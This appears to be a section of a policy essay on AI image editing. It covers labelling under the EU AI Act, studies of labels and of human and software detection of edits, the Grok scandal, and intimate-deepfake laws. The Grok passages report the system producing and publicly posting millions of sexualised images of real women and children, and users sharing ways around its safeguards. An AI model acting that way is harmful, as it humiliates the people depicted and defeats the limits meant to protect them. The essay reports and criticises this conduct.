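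The Code also supplies three optional icons for visible labels: one for fully AI-generated content, one for content that AI has modified, and a basic one that links to more information. In user tests, people noticed and understood the icons better when they included a word such as "modified". Separating generated from modified content helps with edited photographs like the volunteer's, which shows a real candidate on a real stage. But a voter who sees "modified" still can't tell whether the campaign corrected the lighting or fabricated the crowd.

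### Whether the label reaches the viewer

A platform that only hosts other people's pictures is not a deployer. The guidelines strongly encourage platforms to preserve marks and labels, but Article 50 doesn't require it. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce the risks they pose to elections and public debate, and lists prominent marking as one possible measure.

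In practice, platforms have mostly relied on the people who post to disclose AI content, and someone who wants to deceive people is unlikely to do that. Höltervennhoff and colleagues report that Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and LinkedIn all told users to disclose realistic AI content that could mislead, and usually added labels themselves only when someone had used the platform's own AI tools. Facebook, TikTok and LinkedIn had also adopted C2PA, but that doesn't help once a screenshot has removed the provenance record.

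In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Reinisch (2026) writes that Meta has worked on labelling since February 2024. Reinisch runs the company's public policy in Europe, so this is evidence of Meta's intentions but doesn't show how many labels its users see.

### What labels do to belief and sharing

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 7,579 Americans that tested how labels affect the people who see them. Each participant saw one social media post with a misleading AI picture that had circulated online, either with or without a label. They said how likely they were to share the post, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed the post's claim.

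In the first experiment, the label "AI-generated" reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations, roughly enough to move someone from the middle of the group to the 44th percentile. The label "Manipulated" reduced it by 0.27. In the second experiment, an AI-generation label with a warning that the picture could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34.

Labels had less effect on sharing. The plain "AI-generated" label lowered people's stated willingness to share by 0.04 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.07 in the other, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero. People may share a picture because it is funny or makes their side look good, whether or not they think it's real. So a label may persuade some of the voters who see the picture of the packed square without much reducing how many see it.

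These results come from late 2023, when fewer people knew what image models could do. Some participants also said they hadn't noticed the label, even though they saw only one post. People would presumably miss it more often in a busy feed.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect*, found a larger effect in April 2025. They showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, half with AI pictures and half with genuine news photographs. Two groups saw labels on three of the six AI pictures, and a third group saw no labels. "AI-generated" labels reduced people's confidence that the event had happened by 0.27 standard deviations, and "Misleading" labels reduced it by 0.28. The sample was young and well educated, so it may not represent the people most likely to be fooled.

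The experiment also found that once people had seen labels on some pictures, they trusted the unlabelled ones slightly more, by 0.057 standard deviations. More trust in genuine photographs is good, but more trust in unlabelled fakes would be a serious problem. The increase was clearer for the genuine photographs, and for the unlabelled fakes it could have been chance. The study was too small to show whether the two really differ.

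A rough calculation suggests that labelling only some fakes does more good than harm if enough of them are labelled. On a scale from 0 to 1, a label lowered a fake's credibility by about 0.09, and seeing labels raised the credibility of unlabelled pictures by about 0.02. One label would therefore offset the extra trust in four or five unlabelled fakes. If 70% of fakes go unlabelled, there are two or three unlabelled fakes for each labelled one, so the labels still help overall. At 90% there are nine, and the labels could do more harm than good. This assumes that the extra trust in unlabelled pictures stays the same when labels are rare, though it would probably shrink.

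Labels also reduce trust in accurate posts. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people who judged political news. Labels made AI pictures seem less authentic, as intended, but they also made people less willing to believe and share posts whose news was true.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues found much the same with 1,354 participants, who judged true and false claims accompanied by either AI pictures or human-made ones. Labels reduced belief in both true and false claims with AI pictures, and increased belief in false claims with human-made pictures. Participants seem to have used the label as a shortcut for deciding what was true. A campaign could exploit this by putting a false caption on a real photograph of somebody else's rally, which would need no AI label.

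Visible labels should go on realistic edits that change something viewers would rely on, and hidden marks on everything else. If trivial edits also carry visible labels, people may doubt genuine images. When a charity brightens a real photograph of a flood and the post then carries a warning about AI, some people will doubt the flood. Deciding which edits need a visible label requires judgement about meaning, which is hard to build into software, but a labelling mistake does less harm than a needless refusal.

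For the rally picture, the evidence favours an obvious illustration over a labelled photograph. A label lowers average belief by perhaps a quarter of a standard deviation, so many people would still believe the picture. The volunteer can also crop out a label's icon, but cropping can't easily make a cartoon look like a photograph.

### When everyone knows the picture is fake

A fake can influence people even after they accept that it is fake. In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026), deepfake videos still swayed participants who said they believed the warning and knew the video was fake. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes another study in which manipulated clips reduced support for politicians even among viewers who suspected a fake. Fact-checks did not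 fully restore that support. Both studies used video, which may make a stronger impression than a still image.

A label on the White House's picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong would therefore have helped her only partly. Fewer people would have thought she wept during her arrest. But viewers would still have seen a realistic image of her in tears, published by the government that was prosecuting her, and some of the humiliation would have remained.

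Labels protect the person depicted best when the harm comes from a false claim of fact. The first court to judge Bendels's picture objected that nothing in the post marked it as a joke, and a clear label would have largely met that objection. Fewer people would have thought the sheet of paper really carried those words, though Faeser might still have resented the picture and, on a strict consent view, would still have had a complaint. A label would have done less for Morgan. Her co-workers could have learned from it that someone had altered the portrait, but the newsletter would still have shown the altered portrait instead of her own face.

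A label is almost useless to the colleague undressed in the picture, because the picture humiliates them even when everyone knows it is fake. A provider that made the picture and labelled it would still give the man exactly what he wanted. Benn's and de Ruiter's arguments for consent don't depend on anyone mistaking the picture for a real photograph.

The European Commission likewise says that labelling a picture should not affect whether it is illegal. The EU has separately banned, subject to conditions, AI systems that make intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.

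The hidden mark may help the colleague a little afterwards. If the picture turns up on a website and someone insists it is real, a watermark would show that an AI tool had made or changed it, and could identify the company to complain to, but it wouldn't identify the man. OpenAI tells developers not to infer an account or an individual from a check, and the European Commission wants marks to leave out information about the creator to protect users' privacy.

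## Whether people and software can detect edited photographs

Pictures often reach their audience without a label or watermark, and then the only evidence of an edit is in the picture itself. If people or software could reliably find that evidence, an image editor could safely refuse fewer requests. Newspapers would reject the picture of the packed square, and the colleague could easily show that the nude was fake. If they can't, the editor's checks matter more, because nobody may catch the harmful edits those checks miss.

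### Four tasks that people call detection

In the rally case, detecting the edit could mean saying that somebody altered the photograph, identifying the crowd as the altered part, working out that the square was half empty, or judging that the change would mislead voters. Success at one of these tasks may not help much with the others.

Even if software correctly marks a patch of pavement in a street photograph as edited, the patch looks the same whether the edit removed a litter bin or a witness. To find out what was there before, someone needs another record of the scene, such as the earlier post that exposed the White House's altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong.

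Judging whether a change misleads also requires knowledge from outside the picture. A detector can't distinguish a photographer who removed a stray object from someone who fabricated an image. Deng (2026) complains in *Attention Capture Is Not Detection* that platforms give their images the same label.

Detecting altered pixels cannot establish whether the person pictured consented to the edit or whether the image is being used to deceive. An intimate edit that a couple agreed on can leave the same traces as one made from a colleague's portrait without consent. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also note in *WildAIGC-Bench* that a genuine picture posted with the wrong date can support a false story.

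### How well people spot edits

Nightingale, Wade and Watson (2017), in *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?*, tested whether people could detect edits a researcher had made by hand. In their first experiment, 707 people each judged ten photographs, half of them altered. They classified 66% correctly, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Anyone who suspected an edit then chose which of nine regions had been altered. Participants located 45% of the changes, compared with 24% expected from guessing.

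In the second experiment, 659 people had to choose a region even when they thought the photograph was genuine. They classified 62% of the photographs correctly and located 56% of the changes, whereas guessing would have located 17%. Relative to chance, they were much better at locating a change than at judging whether there was one.

People noticed physically impossible changes, such as a shadow on the wrong side of a face, more often than plausible ones, such as missing wrinkles. The misaligned cuff in the Princess of Wales's family photograph was a physically impossible detail, a kind of clue that AI editors have made rarer.

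*CannyEdit* (2025) introduces an editing method and tests it on 137 people. It reports that when they saw an edited picture next to a real one, general users picked out the edit 49% of the time and people with experience of AI images 42%. Guessing would give 50%, and the developers had already excluded people who did badly in a screening test. Participants identified edits by other methods 76% to 89% of the time, so detection depended heavily on the editor used. These results come from the method's developers, who have an interest in a favorable outcome.

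People did a little better in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026). The 153 participants were 63.8% accurate on ordinary AI edits, but the editing models were several years old.

In *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a much newer editor, ChatGPT Images 2.0, to reverse the apparent results in 52 published pictures of tumours and protein tests. They showed the edited pictures and the originals to 24 researchers with doctorates, whose average accuracy in telling them apart was 50.5%. The researchers were no more likely to flag a fake than a genuine picture, flagging 38.5% of each.

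That result doesn't apply directly to a family photograph, where viewers know what faces and shadows should look like. Luo and colleagues also kept only the edits that worked, after an average of five to ten attempts each, though someone who wants to deceive people can do the same.

Deng's eye-tracking study helps explain why people miss edits. It used webcams to follow the gaze of 59 people as they judged whether pictures were genuine, some of which AI had altered. Participants spent about 60% of their viewing time on large edits and 16% on small ones. Their accuracy depended mainly on whether the change made sense. In one bedroom scene, the AI replaced a dog with either a cat or a toaster. People could look straight at a plausible change and still call the picture genuine.

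Voters may therefore struggle to detect such edits. They will look at a crowd added to a photograph of a rally because it is large, but they may not recognize it as fake because rallies usually have crowds. The tears added to Levy Armstrong's face were just as plausible, and they were a smaller change.

Locating AI edits isn't easy either. *SAGI* (2025) asked people to draw a box around whatever they thought AI had changed. In one category of pictures, they recognised edits with 60% accuracy, and their boxes scored 0.28 for intersection over union (IoU). IoU is the area shared by the box and the real change, divided by the total area they cover together. A perfect box scores 1, and a box the same size as the change that scored 0.28 would cover about 44% of it.

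Results vary even more for pictures that AI generated from scratch. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), 1,664 people averaged 85% accuracy on portraits, while *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) reports 54% on a different set of images. Accuracy depends heavily on the pictures used, and both figures are weak evidence of how well people can spot one false detail in a real photograph.

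Two studies tested whether training helps people detect generated faces. *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* reports that, in an experiment with 184 people, those given a short training session were 2.79 percentage points more accurate than the others. They became better at spotting fake faces but worse at recognising real ones. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* found that pointing out typical flaws and giving feedback helped both ordinary people and "super-recognisers", who are unusually good with faces. These results are encouraging, but future editors may not produce the flaws that people have learned to look for.

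### How software looks for an edit

Software can use clues that people can't see. A camera sensor leaves faint random noise across a photograph, and saving the file adds a regular compression pattern. Many AI editors turn the photograph into a compact internal description and rebuild the picture from it. The rebuilt parts lose some of the original noise and pick up traces of the generating process.

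Some detectors give the whole picture a single score for how likely it is to be AI-made. Others look for regions whose noise or compression doesn't match their surroundings, or for unnatural boundaries between regions. They score each pixel to produce a map of suspected changes. Pixels above a threshold, usually 0.5, count as altered.

Plain accuracy is a poor measure of how well software marks the edited pixels in a picture. If an edit covers a tenth of the picture, software that marks nothing still labels 90% of the pixels correctly. Researchers therefore often report the F1 score, which combines the share of marked pixels that had really changed with the share of changed pixels that the software marked. F1 is 0.5 if both shares are 50%, and 1 if both are 100%.

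### Why repainting the whole frame causes trouble

Comparing regions of a photograph works well when an edit changes only one patch. In *TGIF2* (Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2026), the tools CAT-Net and TruFor had average F1 scores of 0.89 and 0.75 on such edits. When the AI model had repainted the whole picture, their scores fell to 0.02 and 0.14.

The tools failed because they search for a patch that differs from its surroundings. A full repaint puts the invented crowd and the real candidate through the same process, so that difference largely disappears. General-purpose editors usually repaint the whole image.

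A detector that scores the whole picture may detect the repainting, but its score doesn't show what the user changed. Nebioglu and colleagues put real photographs through only the encoding and rebuilding step, without changing anything in the scene, and one detector still flagged 91% of them as fake. Such a detector would score a family portrait with slightly better light much like the rally with an invented crowd.

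Retraining the detection tool MMFusion on fully repainted pictures raised its average F1 score from 0.13 to 0.74. But versions that Mareen and colleagues trained on one AI model's edits did much worse on edits by other models.

Some retrained tools had also learned to predict which object somebody would want to edit. In one photograph, the AI had changed a sign in the background, but the retrained TruFor marked a tennis racket. *Can You Find the Edit When Nothing Looks Wrong?* (2026) describes a benchmark that could expose a related shortcut. It pairs a plausible replacement for an object with an absurd one, so researchers can check whether a tool finds edits only when they look odd.

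### Tests on editors that follow written instructions

*LocateEdit-Bench* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from 231,000 edits by four image editors that take written instructions. Its team, which is not the one behind EditReward, trained eight tools to find the changed region. The table gives F1 and then IoU for three of them.

| Tool | Original quality | After JPEG compression | After blurring |
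|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer | 0.87 / 0.77 | 0.83 / 0.72 | 0.83 / 0.73 |
| Mesorch | 0.86 / 0.77 | 0.81 / 0.71 | 0.83 / 0.73 |
| PSCC-Net | 0.76 / 0.62 | 0.71 / 0.57 | 0.50 / 0.43 |

These are good scores, and the better tools still worked fairly well on pictures degraded in the ways common online. But the tools had been trained on edits by the same four image editors used in the tests. When Wu and colleagues trained them on one editor and tested them on the others, performance dropped substantially. A newsroom rarely knows which image editor produced a suspicious picture, and new editors appear all the time.

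The test also leaves out two things a newsroom would need to know. All 24,000 test pictures contained an edit, so the scores don't show how often a tool would wrongly mark part of an unedited photograph. The edits added, replaced or altered objects but never removed one, so the scores show little about how well a tool would detect that a witness had been erased from a photograph.

### Tests on pictures from the internet

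Researchers can avoid some of these problems by collecting fakes that have already circulated. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) gathered 1,975 images, along with video and audio, from social media and from users of a detection service. It measured detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen genuine picture, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUC of leading open-source image detectors was 45% lower than on earlier tests, a drop that would take a nearly perfect detector close to guessing. Commercial tools did better but trailed human forensic analysts.

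The best commercial detector had 82% accuracy on that collection, while three open-source models reached only 61% to 69%, even after further training on it. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, raised the accuracy of one of the simpler models to 81% by tuning it more carefully.

Commercial tools vary widely in how well they detect edits. In a test of three on altered biomedical pictures, the best had an AUC of 0.79 and the worst had 0.485, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

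Yu and colleagues published a newer collection of 600 AI-made or AI-edited pictures and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects in October 2026, and tested 24 detectors. The table includes balanced accuracy, the average of the share of AI pictures a detector catches and the share of genuine photographs it accepts. Guessing gives 50%.

| Detectors | AI pictures caught | Genuine photographs wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
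|---|---|---|---|
| Ten image detectors (average) | 27.6% | 11.6% | 58.0% |
| Six AI models specialised in forensics (average) | 38.7% | 17.8% | 60.4% |
| Eight general-purpose AI models (average) | 51.9% | 5.6% | 73.1% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (best overall) | 60.0% | 1.6% | 79.2% |

One image detector averaged 95% balanced accuracy on eight earlier tests but only 61% on this one. General-purpose models did better, partly because they could use facts about the world. Kimi K3, for example, rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived the wildfire.

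AI models also use whatever surrounds a picture. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol detected 62% of 126 pictures from posts and collages when given the whole file, but only 34% after Yu and colleagues cropped the file to the picture. The cropping sometimes removed a caption or a visible AI watermark. General knowledge would help less with a small local rally that nobody else had photographed.

Small edits were the hardest to detect. In 17 of the collection's 20 pairs of original and edited pictures, most detectors accepted both versions as genuine. In one case, someone had reportedly submitted an altered photograph as proof of clearing a fire hazard. The edit had removed two vehicles parked in front of a building, and none of the 24 detectors accepted the original and rejected the edited version.

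Twenty pairs are too few for a precise estimate. The collection also contains only fakes that somebody had already documented, so it can't show how well detectors work on fakes that nobody has caught.

### False alarms from ordinary phone cameras

A phone may merge several exposures, sharpen a moving face and remove noise with a neural network before the owner sees the picture. This processing can resemble an AI editor's changes, so a detector may confuse the two. In a small test, *Deepfakes* (2025) found that iPhone pictures significantly reduced most detectors' accuracy.

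von Stryk and Keuper (2026), in *LAION-Mobile*, ran twelve detectors on genuine phone photographs, 9,115 of them for all but one detector. They first set the score that counts as "fake" using pictures from an older kind of AI model, and several detectors then flagged 11% or fewer of the real photographs. When they set it using modern AI pictures, the detectors flagged between 17% and 91%. A provider could therefore advertise a low false-alarm rate that no longer holds in practice.

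Most of the photographs came from older phones, such as the iPhone 6, and almost none came from models released since 2021. The study shows that many detectors flag ordinary phone pictures, but it can't show how much the newest cameras add to the problem.

Newer cameras also make it harder to say what counts as a genuine photograph. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (2026) shows that AI zoom and night modes can add details that were not in the scene. In one example, a night mode made the picture prettier but left a QR code unreadable. The paper proposes a way to recover the picture as it was before that processing, which would help a court or a newspaper more than being told only that the picture is "AI".

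A false alarm could discredit a bystander who photographed a police beating, and would give the officers a technical-sounding reason to call the picture fake. Where fakes are rare, false alarms could also outnumber correct detections.

### Detection comes after the picture exists

People who want the editor to serve its user rely on platforms, newspapers and courts to act after a picture has been edited. A good detector would help all three. A platform could check pictures as people upload them, but the best detector in Yu and colleagues' test missed two fifths of the AI pictures, and a picture sent in a private message may never go through such a check.

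Yu and colleagues note that people may discover a small edit only days after publication, when a reporter finds the original or the creator explains what they did. If the campaign posts the packed square the day before the vote, a correction a few days later will come too late to affect how people vote.

The colleague may not need a detector. The original portrait is on the company website, so anyone who compares the two pictures can see where the face came from. But people in the office will have seen the fake before anyone makes the comparison.

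## Whether the user or the company should answer for a harmful edit

If a man uses an image editor to make a fake nude and people in an office see it, somebody should answer for it. That could be the man, the company whose editor made the image, or both. Courts and lawmakers have had to work on the question of who is responsible since the Grok scandal of early 2026.

### How the Grok scandal unfolded

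On 29 December 2025, xAI's social network X gave users a one-click way to alter photographs with Grok, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Users could also reply to a post, mention Grok's account and write what they wanted changed. The account then posted the altered picture publicly.

Requests to Grok for images rose sharply after 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a picture it had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the next nine. Many people asked it to remove the clothes of women and children, dress them in bikinis or put them in sexual positions.

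*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes a 2 January post from Grok's account on X that admitted "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent fixes. The feature stayed open to everyone for about another week.

On 9 January (8 January, according to Conger and colleagues), X restricted Grok's image editing on X to paying users. The number of pictures fell sharply, but Futurism pointed out that subscribers could still undress people in pictures and that Grok's website still offered this for free. On 14 January, X stopped all users, including subscribers, from using Grok's account to put real people in revealing clothing. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* adds that X also promised to block pictures of real people in bikinis where they were illegal.

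After that, the account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits didn't apply to Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make sexual pictures in private.

### Three counts of the pictures

Three teams estimated how much of Grok's output was sexual. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, randomly sampled 20,000 of 4.6 million images. The New York Times ran two AI models over 525,000 images, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, and its reporters checked some by hand. In *Grok Unleashed*, written for the non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) had a Google model describe 20,000 images and checked 100 of them by hand.

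| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | The New York Times | AI Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 29 December to 8 January | 31 December to 8 January | 25 December to 1 January |
| What counted | Anyone in a sexual position, in clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or coated in suggestive fluid | Sexualised images of women | Anyone in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini |
| Share of images | 65% | At least 41% | 53% |
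| Estimated total | About 3 million | At least 1.8 million | None |

Much of the gap arises because the teams counted different groups of people. The Center's 65% includes men and children. Its figure for women alone was almost 2 million, a little over 40% of all the images. In Bouchaud's collection, 81% of the people in minimal attire looked like women, so pictures of women in minimal attire made up about 43% of the total. The three teams therefore nearly agree about women, although they used different software and definitions. Some of that agreement may be chance, since Bouchaud's collection ends a week before the other two.

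The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of about 23,000 from them. With so few cases, the estimate could have fallen anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 by chance alone. On 15 January, 29% of the images of children in the sample were still publicly available, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

The Center looked only at finished pictures, without the original photographs or the requests, so it couldn't tell whether Grok had edited a photograph or invented the whole picture, whether the original was already sexual, or whether the person had agreed. Some of the 3 million will be people's bikini pictures of themselves. Engadget nevertheless presented the figures as a measure of "nonconsensual sexual images of real people", which the Center hadn't established.

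Other evidence suggests that many of the people pictured hadn't agreed to the edits. The Guardian reported that a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin had analysed about 500 posts addressed to Grok, and nearly three-quarters asked for non-consensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added. Bouchaud also looked at replies that called on Grok, and in 97.5% of them the person making the request hadn't written the original post. That figure includes people who only asked Grok a question, so it isn't a rate of undressing requests, but it shows how normal it was on X to use Grok on other people's posts.

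### What the scandal shows about serving the user

This looks like what happens when an image editor does whatever its users ask. It is a better test of the idea that a company can supply the tool and leave all the blame to the user than of the case Joanne Jang made at OpenAI. Jang never argued for a tool without limits, so it isn't a fair test of that case.

Comparing the company behind Grok to a pen manufacturer works poorly because the company published the images as well as making the tool. Someone who uses an image editor to make a nude of a colleague normally still has to decide whether to show it to anybody. On X, Grok's own account posted the image, often in a reply under the woman's post.

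The company's choices also changed the amount of harm within days. Harmful edits rose fourteenfold over New Year because X had added a convenient feature and its owner, Musk, had shown users an amusing use for it, not because users had become that much crueler. The numbers dropped when X put the feature behind a paywall. Nobody can separate the effect of the feature from the effect of Musk's publicity, but both came from the company or its owner rather than from ordinary users.

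X may have benefited from this. On 6 January its head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that the site had just had its highest engagement ever, though he did not mention the images.

The software could also have recognised the problem in this case. When a stranger types "put her in a bikini" under a woman's photograph, there is little doubt about the intent, whereas a request to add a crowd to a rally could come from a film designer. A strict filter on requests like the first would have inconvenienced hardly anyone except the few people who wanted to see themselves in swimwear.

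### When the company sues the user

In July 2026, xAI sued a South Carolina man it accuses of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. No court has ruled on the accusation. If it is true, few people would object to making him pay. A provider is also well placed to bring such a case because it can connect a picture to an account, while the victim may have only the picture.

But lawsuits against individuals can't handle large numbers of harmful edits. The 20,000 images in Bouchaud's collection, a tiny part of what Grok posted, came from requests by about 8,500 people. If even one in ten of those people had broken a law, there would be about 850 defendants from this collection alone. And because the company chooses the defendants, these lawsuits will never hold it responsible.

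### When states sue the company

On 23 November 2026, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon, both Democrats, sued several of Musk's companies, including X, its parent SpaceX, and xAI, which has since renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, describes the two cases as separate but similar.

Virginia's case is partly about design. It alleges that the company removed industry-standard safeguards and promoted a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity. It also alleges that the company's published instructions told Grok to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" don't necessarily mean somebody is under age. OpenAI did the opposite in 2025, treating people of doubtful age as children. Virginia says that restricting the feature to subscribers in January "simply made that generation profitable", and that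 the company was slow to act when users openly shared ways to get around Grok's limits.

A company can reasonably assume good intent from the woman who wants strangers removed from her beach photograph. If Virginia's account is right, xAI also assumed good intent when the request itself made bad intent obvious.

The other part is about what the company told the public. Virginia alleges that X made false or misleading statements in January about having stopped people from editing real people into revealing clothes, since users could still do so through Grok's app and website. In its announcement, *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (Duncan, 2026), Oregon similarly accuses the companies of promoting X and Grok as safe while failing to prevent non-consensual sexualised images.

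These are allegations, and both lawsuits draw heavily on news reports. SpaceX Super Intelligence replied that explicit images of real people made without their consent have "no place on X or in Grok". It said it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it suspends accounts and notifies the police. It believes people who try to make such material should be prosecuted "to the fullest extent of the law".

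The states are suing under consumer protection laws, which don't fit the harm well. Virginia accuses the companies of misleading consumers about how well they were protected from harmful images. That describes someone who scrolls through X and sees a picture they were told they wouldn't see. A woman undressed in a Grok edit may never have had an X account, so she may not be one of those consumers. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation, an order against further violations, and the surrender of any profits. A win would give companies a reason to keep their safety promises, though a company that made none might have less to fear from the claim about misleading consumers.

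### Who could have prevented the harm most easily

The user and the company can both be to blame for a harmful edit, and blaming one doesn't make the other less responsible. If a man asks for a nude of his colleague, he is fully to blame for asking, and the company can still be to blame for making it.

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of accidents should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. A malicious user deserves punishment in any case, but Calabresi's principle also helps decide what to expect of the company. The company can block the nude image of the colleague at almost no cost, because everything it needs to know is in the photograph and the request. Only the volunteer knows what the picture of the packed square is for, so the volunteer should bear more of the responsibility for it.

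On this principle, a provider should answer for harm that it could foresee from what users gave it and that ordinary safeguards would have prevented. Fedorczyk argues similarly in *Chatbot-driven sexual abuse* that developers must build safeguards in from the start, not add them later. The principle also excuses a provider if someone went to great effort to defeat its good safeguards.

If a provider is responsible only for what it knows, it can avoid responsibility by not finding out. A company that never checks uploaded photographs can always say that it didn't know what was in them. The legal test therefore has to be what a careful provider would have known.

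### The European ban

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amends the AI Act to ban AI that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's consent. This ban has been in force since 2 December 2026. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. Breaches of the AI Act's bans carry its highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

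Consent to an intimate edit must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", and the person depicted must give it for each picture. A user who ticks a box to say that a colleague agreed hasn't supplied the colleague's consent. If a product is meant for making intimate pictures, its provider needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted.

A provider breaks the ban by selling a tool intended to make such pictures without consent, like the apps that advertise undressing. A provider also breaks it if the system's design makes such pictures a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The second case matters more for general-purpose editors.

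Both parts of that test must hold. An editor doesn't break the ban merely because it could draw a nude. A single freak result wouldn't count as reproducible, but a trick that users share and that works every time would. The provider must take foreseeable misuse into account and correct misuse that people report, including ways around its safeguards.

The regulation counts safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such pictures or make them sufficiently unlikely, but it sets no numerical threshold. In OpenAI's September test, the checks on its better model still let through an unsafe picture for 0.52% of deliberately difficult sexual requests. A regulator could reasonably accept that rate or decide it is too high for a product with so many users. The standard should also rise over time, because a provider will find it hard to call its safeguards adequate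 when its competitors' are much better.

A deployer, such as a company that uses an editor in its work, breaks the ban only if it uses the editor for the purpose of making forbidden material. An advertising agency may use an editor with poor safeguards to brighten pictures of shoes, and it isn't liable if the editor accidentally produces a nude. But if the agency's staff set out to make a fake nude of a rival, the agency breaks the ban even if they have to get around strong safeguards to do it.

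A man who edits a photo out of spite to make his colleague appear naked isn't a deployer under the regulation, so he falls under criminal law, which the regulation expressly keeps in place.

### What the ban leaves out

Under the ban, an edit counts as manipulation only if it exposes more of somebody's intimate parts or changes the nature of a sexual act. Brightening an existing nude, changing its background or adding a heading is therefore exempt. Benn would disagree, having argued that putting a filter over a secret sex recording still requires the consent of the people in it. The exemption means ordinary photo software doesn't have to check for consent whenever someone adjusts the contrast. But a heading that gives the person's name and employer can be the cruellest part of a picture.

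The ban also excludes cartoonish pictures and realistic ones in which clothing still covers the intimate parts, so it would miss the ordinary bikini pictures that a great many people asked Grok for. Futurism cites a report by Decoherence Media that users had Grok put women, including a Holocaust survivor, in bikinis with swastikas on them. It is strange that a law adopted six months after the scandal doesn't cover such pictures.

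One reason to draw the line there is that a ban on revealing clothes would affect shops that let customers try on swimwear virtually, and would require officials to decide how much skin is too much. The regulation's stated defence for restricting free expression and business is partly that it is so narrow. It applies the consent view to a small class of pictures that nearly everyone condemns, and requires only reasonable safeguards from providers. Someone looking for rules acceptable to everyone would propose roughly the same thing, though the Holocaust survivor might reasonably reject the part about bikinis.

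### American and British law

The US Take It Down Act, which Donald Trump signed in May 2025, mostly applies after somebody has posted a picture. The act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate picture of an identifiable person without consent, including AI fakes that look authentic. For pictures of adults, the publisher must also have intended or caused harm. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such pictures within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted. That is quick for a legal remedy, but a picture can spread through an office before it is removed.

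The Act doesn't make it a crime to create and keep a fake nude of an adult, and it doesn't require the maker of an image editor to refuse such requests. It comes closest to the view that the editor should serve its user while the law deals with misuse afterwards. It fits Grok poorly because it was aimed at people who post pictures. When a chatbot's account posts them automatically, the company could dispute that it "knowingly" published each one.

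England and Wales have gone further in holding the user responsible. Sharing a fake intimate picture without consent has been a crime there since January 2024. Since February 2026 it has also been a crime to create one of an adult, or to ask for one, without consent or a reasonable belief in it. A user who makes such a picture commits the offence even if he never shows it to anyone. Kirkpatrick's argument about the private fake has in effect become law. The English definition of an intimate picture also includes people in only their underwear, so it should cover more of what Grok produced than the EU's does, although whether it covers bikinis could be disputed.

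In January 2026, the British government said it would also use a bill then before Parliament to make it a crime to supply tools designed for undressing people. An offence worded that way would easily cover an app sold for the purpose, but would be harder to apply to a general-purpose editor with weak safeguards, which Grok was.

| | EU ban | US Take It Down Act | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
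| Making a fake intimate picture of an adult | Forbidden for deployers; private users left to criminal law | Not a crime under the Act | A crime, even if nobody else sees it |
| Sharing it | Left to other laws | A federal crime, with removal within 48 hours of a valid request | A crime |
| Supplying the editor | Forbidden if made for the purpose, or if the pictures are foreseeable and the safeguards inadequate | No duty to refuse | Government proposal of January 2026 for tools designed for the purpose |
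| Closest view | Consent, limited by what safeguards can reasonably achieve | Serving the user, with punishment afterwards | Consent |

The EU's approach is the best of these for the colleague because only it gives the provider a clear reason to refuse to make the picture. It works better alongside something like the English offence, since otherwise the man could try another tool at no risk to himself.

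### Harmful edits that aren't sexual

None of these intimate-image laws protects people from a humiliating edit that isn't sexual. Bouchaud describes teenagers who posted photographs of themselves with innocent requests, such as to appear as a ballerina, and strangers who then added their own requests. One stranger asked Grok to put a girl in an SS uniform, and Grok did.

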